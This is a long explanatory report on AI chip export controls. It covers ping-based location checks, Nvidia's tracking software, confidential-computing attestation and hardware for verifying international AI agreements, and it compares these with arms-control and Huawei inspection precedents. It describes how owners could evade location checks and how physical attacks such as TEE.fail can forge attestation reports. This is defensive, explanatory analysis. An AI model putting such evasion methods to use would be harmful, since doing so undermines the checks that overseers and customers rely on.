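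In March, Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in private: "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his account isn't neutral, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) independently supports it, reporting a successful, if rudimentary, prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip.

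By early December the bill was close to becoming law. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed adding it and related measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress still had to vote on the package.

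### Working out a location from a response time

A ping-based check works because no signal travels faster than light. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the server measures how long the round trip took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

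Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer reaches the server 5 ms after the server sends its query, the signal had at most 2.5 ms for each direction, so the chip is within about 500 km if the signal travelled by fibre. Radio and laser links through the air can be faster than fibre, but no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which puts the chip within about 750 km in any case.

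A distant chip can't answer quickly, but a slow answer doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because cables take detours and both the network and the signing add delay. Suppose a customer has permission to use a chip in Singapore and secretly moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Its answers to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 ms at the speed of light, or 26 ms through a perfectly straight fibre. An answer within 5 ms therefore rules out Shenzhen, but not Malaysia, which is less than 30 km from the centre of Singapore.

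Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical version that uses past delays to find the most likely location. This can be more precise, but it protects less against cheating. The chip's owner can't make its answers arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, but can shift the estimate by delaying them by different amounts.

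Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. A check that accurate would need a server close to the chip and an almost exact figure for how long the chip takes to sign.

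The check also assumes that the key never leaves the chip. If the owner could copy it to a computer in Singapore, that computer could respond promptly while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The server must be where its operator says it is and must measure time correctly, and the operator must report the results honestly. An American regulator would be unlikely to accept a server run by the Chinese customer, and the customer may not want to reveal the locations of its data centres to an American operator.

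Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip was when it responded, not what it is computing or who is using it over the internet. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Singapore without moving it, so the Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, disconnected or smuggled.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers software that can do some of this. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's server sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud, but cannot change how the chip works. Nvidia said it would publish the program's code so that customers could inspect it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates a chip's location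 from these readings and communication delays.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. The service so far covers more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. Nvidia has given no starting date. It also has not said whether the requirement will apply to older equipment, according to *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 凤凰网. The article cautions against describing the software as a built-in GPS device or a remote shutdown system.

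The Fleet Intelligence software would be less useful for the H20, the chip that started the dispute. According to Nvidia's technical description, attestation, through which a chip proves its identity with its built-in key, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation, which the software can monitor but not authenticate this way.

### Whether a disclosed control is a backdoor

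According to Caixin, the CAC regarded tracking and remote shutdown technology as a backdoor in itself. But a backdoor is usually defined as hidden, so a location check required by a published law would not be one. The difference matters because a buyer who knows about a control can refuse the chip, disconnect it from the internet or keep it away from important work.

Disclosure doesn't remove the danger, however. A Chinese power company that knew Washington could switch off its chips would be no better able to keep them running. For such a buyer, it is more useful to ask what the control lets someone else do, and whether the buyer can prevent it:

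| Control | Does the buyer know about it? | Can the buyer refuse it? | What someone else gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret shutdown function | No | No | The power to stop the chip |
| Foster's 2025 proposal for unlicensed chips | Yes | Only by not buying the chip | The power to stop it from starting |
| A compulsory ping-based check | Yes | Only by not buying, or by failing the check | Its approximate location |
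| Fleet Intelligence as first offered | Yes | Yes | Readings that the customer agrees to share |
| Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds | Yes | Probably only by giving up Nvidia's chips | Its identity and location, for American audits |

Foster's proposal is the hardest case for a definition of "backdoor" based on secrecy, because nothing about it was hidden, yet it would have given the American government much of the power that the CAC said it feared. A ping-based check gives far less power, so calling both of them backdoors hides that difference.

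Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that optional software under the user's control, such as a phone's "remote wipe", is not a hardware backdoor. Fleet Intelligence clearly fit this description when customers could choose whether to install it. The description fits less well for a neocloud in Malaysia that has to install it, although the neocloud can still inspect the code.

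### The security argument and the reply

Reber's main argument against kill switches applies no matter who controls them. If every chip of one type has the same shutdown function, an attacker who steals the key or finds a flaw could stop hospital scanners and air-traffic systems as well as smuggled chips. A flaw in the circuits is also permanent, because a software update can't rewire them.

Reber's historical example, the Clipper chip, is better evidence that owners can defeat a built-in control than that criminals can take it over. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt conversations while still letting the government read them. Researchers did find serious flaws in it, but the best known, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, helped users escape the government's access. A checksum of only 16 bits protected the data that the government needed, so a user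 could find fake data that passed the check after about 65,000 attempts on average. Owners' ability to defeat such controls is still a problem for a location check meant to catch smugglers.

Supporters of location checks can reply that a chip doesn't need a kill switch to report where it is. In a ping-based check, the chip receives a random number and returns a signature, and neither message has to affect its other work. Tom's Hardware reports that Ryan Fedasiuk, who has also warned about Chinese models, told the Financial Times that Amazon "can tell you where a package is at any given moment" and that AI chips should be tracked at least as well. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon and its couriers hold the package until they deliver it, whereas a smuggled chip is held by someone who wants to mislead whoever is tracking it.

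The reply addresses the fear of a single switch, but a buyer may still object to how the location check is installed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that manufacturers could add it in a firmware update. Anyone who can issue such updates could use a later one to slow or stop the chip. Nvidia already has this power over its products, so a location check would add little to it. A law requiring the check would matter more, because it would establish that the US government can tell Nvidia how to use that power on foreign-owned chips.

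Researchers have also proposed controls that go well beyond location checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secure processor that would make such checks unnecessary, because governments could enforce rules on the chip remotely. The proposal is meant for international agreements and is not American policy. Still, a Chinese official who read it alongside Foster's plan could reasonably suspect that location checks would be followed by more extensive controls.

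### Why inspecting a finished chip is hard

The day after the summons, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called on Nvidia to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure. Nobody knows how to prove completely that a chip of this size is secure. The H20 is based on the Hopper design, which has about 80 billion transistors, and a hidden function might need only a tiny fraction of them. Nvidia designs the chip with other companies' software, TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, and other firms supply the memory and assemble the boards. Any of these companies might have an opportunity to alter the hardware.

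To see the circuits, an inspector has to open the package, grind away layers of the chip and photograph what remains with an electron microscope. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team created 40 small differences between four real chips and their design files. The other team photographed the chips, compared them with the files and found 37 of the differences. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The other chips were older types, with feature sizes of 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. The team also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard blocks from which engineers build a chip.

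This is a good result, but an H20 is far denser than any of those chips. If we assume, for illustration, that each cell has ten transistors, an H20 would have 8 billion cells. At the same false-alarm rate of about one in 3,000, the inspectors would have to investigate about 2.7 million alarms.

The comparison is also poorly suited to this dispute. It can detect a manufacturer's secret changes to Nvidia's design, but the CAC suspects Nvidia itself. Even if Chinese inspectors obtained the confidential design files they would need, a function that Nvidia had deliberately included would match those files. To find it, they would have to work out what the circuits do, which is much harder than checking whether two images match.

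Inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample and never the chips it will use. If someone had altered 1 per cent of a large delivery, the buyer would need to inspect about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one, and would then have to recognise the alteration. Nvidia can also change the firmware after the inspection. A data centre can refuse firmware updates, but it then misses fixes for newly discovered vulnerabilities.

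### China's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Beijing can reduce its dependence on Nvidia without proving that a backdoor exists. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

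Sales of the more powerful H200 have been irregular since President Trump agreed to allow them in December 2025. Nvidia had sold none to China by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia later confirmed an order, after a few months of uncertainty from Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware. By December it had stopped selling H200s in China, Faisal reports, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the latest quarter.

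These restrictions are weak evidence that Chinese officials really fear a remote shutdown of the H20, because they could also be meant to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Some Chinese buyers evidently think the risk is worth taking. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with its chips into China.

American export rules have openly interrupted the supply of Nvidia chips to China. Washington blocked H20 sales for part of 2025, and another measure intended for the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

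## How a chip can prove what it is running, and to whom

The secret key that lets a chip answer a location check can also let a server give a customer a signed statement identifying itself and the software it has loaded. This is called attestation. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model at great expense and wants to run it in a foreign data centre whose owner it distrusts. On an ordinary rented server, the owner could copy the weights, read every question and answer, or secretly substitute another model. The company wants proof that the owner can't do any of these things.

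Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell hardware meant to provide this proof, using a technology called confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's Blackwell servers. The customer's software runs in a part of the server called a confidential virtual machine. The main processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the server owner's software never holds. The protected area also includes the graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the AI calculations. The hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs, so the weights, prompts and replies stay protected while in use. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's older H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs.

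### From the factory key to the signed report

Encryption is no use to a remote customer if the owner can offer a server that only pretends to encrypt. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how an H100 shows that it is genuine. Nvidia publishes few details, so they intercepted messages between its software and the chip and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. (Fleet Intelligence can't authenticate Hopper chips such as the H100, but the H100 can still attest in its confidential computing mode.)

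At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip. Only a small security processor inside the chip can use this key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Further certificates link this one to Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself and everyone else has to accept as the starting point.

When the chip starts up, permanent code inside it checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of software before running it. The chip measures each piece as it loads by calculating its hash. It then combines its factory secret with the measurements of some of the early software to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports. If that software changes, the signing key changes too.

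The customer now sends a challenge, a fresh random number like the one in a location check. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a guide to the same process on Intel processors, uses a 64-byte number. The signed report has to include the number, so the owner can't change the software and then send a report signed before the change.

An H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The customer's checking program first follows the certificates back to Nvidia's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the one on the server, and checks on an Nvidia website whether any of the others have been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's reference values, the hashes that approved firmware should produce, and compares them with the report. The main processor goes through a similar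 check with its maker, Intel or AMD, because Nvidia's protection can't work without a confidential virtual machine. The customer should send the key that decrypts its model only after all these checks.

### What a valid report establishes

A valid report shows only that the signer held a key backed by the maker's certificates, that it signed these measurements after receiving the customer's challenge, and that the measurements match the reference values. To conclude that a genuine chip started in protected mode with approved software, the customer must also assume that the key has never left the chip and that the chip's measurements are accurate.

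The attestation report is not evidence that the approved software is free of flaws or that the model is safe. A protected server will run a backdoored model just as it would a clean one. The proof covers the customer's own program and weights only if the customer includes their hashes among the measurements, or sends the program and weights over an encrypted channel after the check. Confidential computing also doesn't cover availability, so the owner can still switch the server off.

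The report also leaves out some parts of the machine. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined Nvidia's B300, on which several customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can confirm that its GPUs are in protected mode, but the report doesn't cover the program that manages the switches, its settings or the routes it has set up. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted its commands to the GPU but left much of the accompanying information readable. A hostile owner could follow the sequence of commands and might be able to reorder or repeat some of them. With protection switched on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million control addresses still returned data to the owner's software, and Nvidia has not explained what they all do. None of the leaks the researchers list exposes weights or prompts, but they could not assess CUDA, the software through which programs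 use the GPU, because its main parts are closed-source.

### Who is still on the list of trusted parties

Confidential computing can remove the customer's need to trust the cloud owner, but the customer must still trust the chip's manufacturer. In attestation, Google Cloud distinguishes the endorser, which vouches for the device, from the reference value provider, which lists the expected measurements. Nvidia fills both roles for its own GPUs, and it also designs the chips and signs their firmware. If Nvidia signed firmware with a hidden function and published that firmware's hash as a reference value, the firmware would pass every check. A thief or a government that obtained Nvidia's root signing key could certify a key belonging to a program that only imitates a GPU.

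The cloud owner can also return to the list by supplying software. Google publishes signed reference values for the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, so a customer can confirm that it got the version Google intended. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a practitioner, Google does not publish the source code, so outsiders can't easily tell what that version does.

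For a Chinese company renting American chips, the method may therefore remove only the need to trust the party it fears least. The company no longer has to trust the hosting firm, such as one in Malaysia, but it still depends on Nvidia and on Intel or AMD, which are subject to American law. The usual check also requires Nvidia's online services, so if Washington ordered Nvidia to stop answering Chinese customers, the chips would keep running but the customers would lose their proof of what the chips were running. An American company renting Huawei chips would have a similar problem, because it would have to accept a certificate from a manufacturer that China's intelligence law obliges to cooperate with the state. A server that combined a Chinese processor with an American GPU would help neither company, since each would have to trust both manufacturers.

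The essay argues that a government would need both the chip maker and the cloud owner. The owner can capture the encrypted data, and the maker may be able to supply the keys. The essay admits that this is partly speculation, since nobody outside Intel and AMD knows which secrets they keep after manufacture. If it is right, the location of the data centre matters as much as the origin of the chip:

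| Customer | Chip | Data centre's owner | Who could defeat the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | American | American | The US government, by compelling both companies |
| Chinese | American | Firm in a third country | The US government, if it also got the owner's help |
| American | American | Chinese | The owner, if it can attack the hardware physically |
| American | Chinese | Chinese | The Chinese government, by compelling both companies |

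The essay cites national security letters, which are secret American demands for customer records. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. That number shows that secret demands are routine, but demanding records is very different from demanding a chip maker's signing keys. A closer precedent is a 2013 case in which an American court ordered the email company Lavabit to hand over its private encryption keys. Lavabit shut down soon afterwards.

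The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, giving it a more modest purpose: "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A cloud company that attacked its own customers would need many employees to keep quiet, and one whistleblower could ruin it. This is a good reason for an American bank to trust an American cloud, but a weaker one where the owner's government can order the attack and punish anyone who talks about it.

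### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the leading protections. The most important attack was *TEE.fail*, by a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, because it worked on current servers. Schneier (2025) wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it defeats the latest protections from all three chip makers. The essay puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner normally has.

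The attack made the proof unreliable as well as exposing one customer's data. According to the essay, the team forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and the report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. An owner who can forge reports this way could run a customer's model with no protection while sending the customer a report that passes verification.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) covers the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had affected the third generation. Intel responded to all three by saying that its products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix to SEV-SNP, AMD's version of confidential computing.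 SecurityWeek quotes the researchers behind TEE.fail as saying that the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's protection as meant to withstand an attacker who has physical access to the server and monitors the connections outside the GPU, but not one who opens up the chip. But a customer who relies on this protection also relies on an Intel or AMD processor, whose maker does not promise to protect against attackers with physical access to the server.

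The exclusion is reasonable when the customer trusts the cloud company and worries about outsiders. Large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks, so a stranger can't simply walk in and take servers apart. These protections don't help when the customer distrusts the building's owner, because the guards work for the owner. The owner can choose which server to attack, take as long as it needs and repeat the attack, while the customer knows only what the server reports. A government that controls the owner can do the same.

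### What has changed since

The hardware weakness remains, and according to the practitioner's essay, no software update can remove it from processors already in use. In a technical paper first released in November 2025, Intel (2026) rates its own products as only partly protecting the secrecy of data in memory against physical attack. The basic mode gives no protection against physical changes to the data, and a stricter mode gives partial protection. Neither mode stops an attacker from replacing the data with an old copy.

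The main progress has been in showing who has custody of a server. An ordinary report doesn't include the machine's location, so an attacker can buy a server, break its security at home and pass it off as part of a respected cloud. Google now publishes a registry of its machines, so a customer can look up the identity number in a report to see whether Google owns the machine. Flashbots, a company that runs confidential servers for cryptocurrency trading, wanted to know whether a report came from a Google data centre or "potentially someone's basement", and has added this check to its software.

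Intel has designed a more general version, in which any hosting company could sign a statement that it owns a particular machine. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the design but reports no known date for its introduction. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the chip maker's root of trust with a second one from the data centre's owner, and Flashbots has a prototype running on Google's cloud. The proposal treats the owner as a disinterested third party, because an owner caught attacking its customers' hardware would lose its reputation and future business.

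All three schemes help customers who trust Google confirm that they are dealing with it. They don't help a Chinese ministry that distrusts Google, because a registry entry only confirms that Google has the machine. They would suit rival states better if both states trusted the machine's owner, for example a company in a neutral country.

An owner may not even need physical access. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's protection that a malicious cloud owner could exploit through software alone. The flaw let the owner read and change protected memory and forge reports. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, but until they do, a valid report may be worthless. The customer therefore has to trust the maker to be competent as well as honest.

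Nvidia says its newest platform, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing across a whole rack of 72 GPUs. The rack also uses Nvidia's own CPUs, so the customer no longer has to trust Intel's or AMD's. This reduces the number of companies the customer must trust, but it gives more power to Nvidia, the one a Chinese customer is most likely to distrust.

### Hardware that rival states could both accept

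Some researchers want these checks to depend on hardware that two rivals could both examine, instead of on a single manufacturer. They mostly have in mind international agreements under which each state would prove that its data centres were following limits on AI. A private customer who wanted a neutral root of trust could use much of the same equipment.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that there may be no organisation that every party would allow to look deeply into its AI work. It therefore proposes hardware, built to a published design, that reports whether a computation followed the agreed rules without revealing the computation. Its central part, a "guarantee processor", would monitor the AI chip and check its use against the rules. This processor could be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled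 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), suggests building it from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust. It also suggests that firmware updates might turn processors already inside AI servers into guarantee processors.

Publishing the guarantee processor's design would remove one obstacle that Chinese inspectors would face with an Nvidia chip, whose design files are confidential. Engineers from both countries could study what the circuits are meant to do, then photograph sample chips to check whether the factory built them that way. The inspectors in the experiment by Puschner and colleagues did best on older types of chip. A guarantee processor could be small, and slow enough to make with an older process, so this kind of inspection is much more realistic for it than for a GPU.

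Control over updates is harder to share. The proposal calls for rules that can change as AI changes, but whoever can install a new version can also install one that makes false reports. The processor could accept only updates that both states have signed, but either state could then block a security fix that the other urgently wanted.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, describes six layers of verification, to avoid relying on any single device. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The separate devices matter most to a state that distrusts the chip's maker, because they can come from a different supplier. According to the study, many of the technologies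 have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a system that combines special-purpose hardware in each country's data centres with one extra data centre that both sides have verified. This shared centre would check evidence from the others and report only whether they had kept to the rules. The report concentrates on chips because inspectors can control physical objects more easily than data or algorithms. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then. These are expert judgements rather than trial results, though they rest on deliberately difficult assumptions,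 including that states will use AI for secret military work.

### What arms control has already tried

Nuclear inspectors and their hosts have faced a similar mutual suspicion. To confirm that a container holds a real warhead, inspectors have to measure its radiation, but a full measurement could reveal how the weapon works. The host fears that an instrument supplied by the inspectors will record secrets, and the inspectors fear that one supplied by the host will give a false result. From 2007, British and Norwegian laboratories worked together on an "information barrier", an instrument that takes the measurement and shows only a pass or a fail. Because both countries helped design it, neither had to accept a device from the other that it could not inspect.

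Joint design doesn't show that the finished instrument matches the drawings, so specialists also propose choosing the instrument at random from several copies. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical instruments, and the inspectors pick one to use and take four others away to dismantle. If the host has altered only one, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors will use it. The host's best strategy is to alter two, which gives it a one-in-nine chance that the inspectors will use an altered instrument without discovering the other. The chance that they will dismantle at least one altered instrument is then two in three. These odds assume that the inspectors would recognise an altered instrument when they took it apart. The host also has to keep the inspectors away from the chosen instrument after it has measured anything secret, because they might recover the measurement.

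Using an old chip can also be a safeguard. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype information barrier built around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer. The chip's designers in the 1970s could hardly have planned for its use in warhead inspections, so it is very unlikely to contain a hidden function for subverting them. An AI data centre can't run on 1970s chips, but the small device that checks it might use parts sold long before anyone proposed an AI treaty.

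Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for further lessons in the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. So far, the pieces that jointly trusted AI hardware would need are at very different stages:

| Piece | Stage |
|---|---|
| Attestation by Intel, AMD and Nvidia | On sale |
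| Google's registry of its own machines | In use |
| Intel's ownership statements for any hosting company | Specified, with no known release date |
| OpenTitan and Caliptra | Complete designs, made for other purposes |
| Guarantee processor for AI chips | Proposal |
| Data centre that rival states have both verified | Proposal |
| Information barrier for warheads | Prototypes, which no treaty has yet required |

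Even a guarantee processor that both states trusted could confirm only what it observed. The much larger AI chip beside it would come from one side's manufacturer and might do unreported work. An outside device that measured the chip's power use and network traffic could expose a large hidden computation but would probably miss a small one, such as copying a secret key.

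## Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment

Britain has tried a more direct way of dealing with a distrusted supplier, which is to have engineers it trusts inspect the supplier's products. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplies equipment for Britain's telephone and broadband networks, and the British government has managed the resulting risk since about 2004. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Its staff look for security flaws in the Huawei products that British operators use or have ordered. The centre is the longest-running public attempt to assure a distrusted supplier's products by inspecting them.

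### Huawei's money and Britain's inspectors

Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but the British government controlled much of what it did. An oversight board has published yearly reports on the centre since 2015. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) explains that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the centre's programme of work. All permanent staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

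The head of the NCSC chaired the Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Government departments, BT and Vodafone also had seats. The government paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check every year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre. The firm reported no major concerns in the audits published from 2018 to 2021.

There were some lapses. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before they reached the NCSC or the operators. The following year, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), an unexplained "contractual matter" limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

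The NCSC, rather than Ernst & Young, assessed the technical work, so a Chinese observer could object that nobody outside the British government had checked it. But the Board, which included several Huawei executives, agreed its reports unanimously, which makes the findings hard to dismiss as British propaganda.

### Matching the source code to the installed software

Programmers write source code, which other people can read. A compiler then translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a telephone base station runs. Inspectors learn far more from source code than from a binary, but their findings would not apply to the network if Huawei gave them the source code for one program and shipped another. To rule this out, the centre wanted to compile the source code itself and show that the result matched the installed software. The Board calls such a match binary equivalence.

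The check is easy if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code, tools and settings always produce an identical binary. The inspector can then compare two hashes. Many builds are not reproducible, because the compiler inserts the date or the name of a folder, or combines files in the order the disk lists them. Developers can prevent this by fixing the date, recording the exact version of every tool and starting each build on a clean machine. The centre set itself a slightly easier target, which allowed differences between the two binaries if Huawei could readily explain each one.

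Inspectors also need the build tools, because a doctored compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed this in a 1984 lecture.

The centre's first attempt, in 2011, failed because it did not have all the source code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, and the inspectors noticed that every new package was larger than the old one. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything. But in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the Board had assured the government that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated", while the inspectors were working from incomplete code.

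Once the inspectors had the complete code, they found that Huawei's build process was disorganised. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes build machines that still contained code from earlier jobs, and compilers that could produce different binaries from the same input. Some components had the same version number but significantly different contents. After a great deal of work, the centre and Huawei built one of four trial products repeatably in 2017. No British operator could install that version, because it needed other software that their networks did not have.

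By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei had achieved it through a special project for Britain rather than by changing how it normally builds software. The Board also pointed out that a match allows the inspectors to treat what they find in the source code as evidence about the network, but does not show that the code is good.

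### Four years of findings

| Year of the work | Product evaluations | Binary equivalence | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product built repeatably | An operating system would lose its maker's support before the products using it retired |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on three more products unfinished | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues; no material progress on earlier problems |
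| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Significantly more vulnerabilities than in 2018, some of them critical |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds, as planned | Progress on known problems, but no overall improvement in quality |

For the first three of these years, the Board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term.

The most detailed evidence concerns the software in Huawei's 4G base station. In 2018 the centre compared two versions to see whether Huawei's engineering had improved. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted connections, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. This is dangerous because when a flaw is found in OpenSSL, the developer has to find and repair every copy. The newer version was better, with only six complete copies and 17 partial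 ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

The centre also counted how often the software used functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available, a common source of serious vulnerabilities. On one circuit board that handles outside traffic, about 1,200 of some 9,600 calls to copying and formatting functions, or one in eight, used unsafe versions, which Huawei's own rules prohibited. In some places, programmers had defined a function with a safe-sounding name that simply called the unsafe one. Someone skimming the source code could have missed this, but the centre counted calls in the binary.

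In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment, and British operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but the repair included a new command that switched off some of the product's other defences. The NCSC attributed the command, which could look like a backdoor, to Huawei's poor process for making repairs.

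In both 2019 and 2020, the NCSC stated that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Its technical director, Ian Levy, said that poor engineering worried him more than Chinese spying through Huawei, and called the company's security "very, very shoddy", according to Silicon UK's *NCSC Expert Calls Huawei Security 'Very, Very Shoddy'*. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain.

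This is good evidence about the flaws the inspectors found, from an agency with no obvious reason to excuse China. It is much weaker evidence that there was no sabotage. If someone had deliberately added one ordinary-looking mistake to a product that already had hundreds, the inspectors might have found it without being able to tell it from the rest. A state that wanted to attack the network might also have been able to use the existing flaws without adding any.

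The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how Huawei's products changed from year to year. The NCSC attributed the rise in 2019 to better inspection and a few badly written components, and did not think the products had become worse. The reports cannot show whether Huawei's products were worse than those of its competitors, because they contain no similar figures for Ericsson or Nokia.

### Huawei's position

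IET's *Operators must stop installing Huawei 5G kit from next September* notes that Huawei has repeatedly denied being a threat to national security. Huawei also rejected the centre's 2016 findings on its build process, but two years later it accepted the technical criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving its software engineering. A Huawei spokesperson told ITPro, in *Huawei poses 'significantly increased risk' to UK network operators*, that the Board's findings were "vital input" for this work.

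The NCSC saw no credible plan for the promised money in 2018 or 2019, and the critical flaws of 2019 were in a product that had already been through the improvement programme. Huawei did better on specific repairs. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced just over half of the circuit boards that ran the unsupported operating system. A quarter still needed work, and the rest had reached the end of their supported lives. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year.

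### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

None of these findings led Britain to ban Huawei. In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the government still allowed the company a restricted role outside the core of the 5G network, with the centre's inspections as one of the conditions. Six months later it reversed this decision, citing American sanctions.

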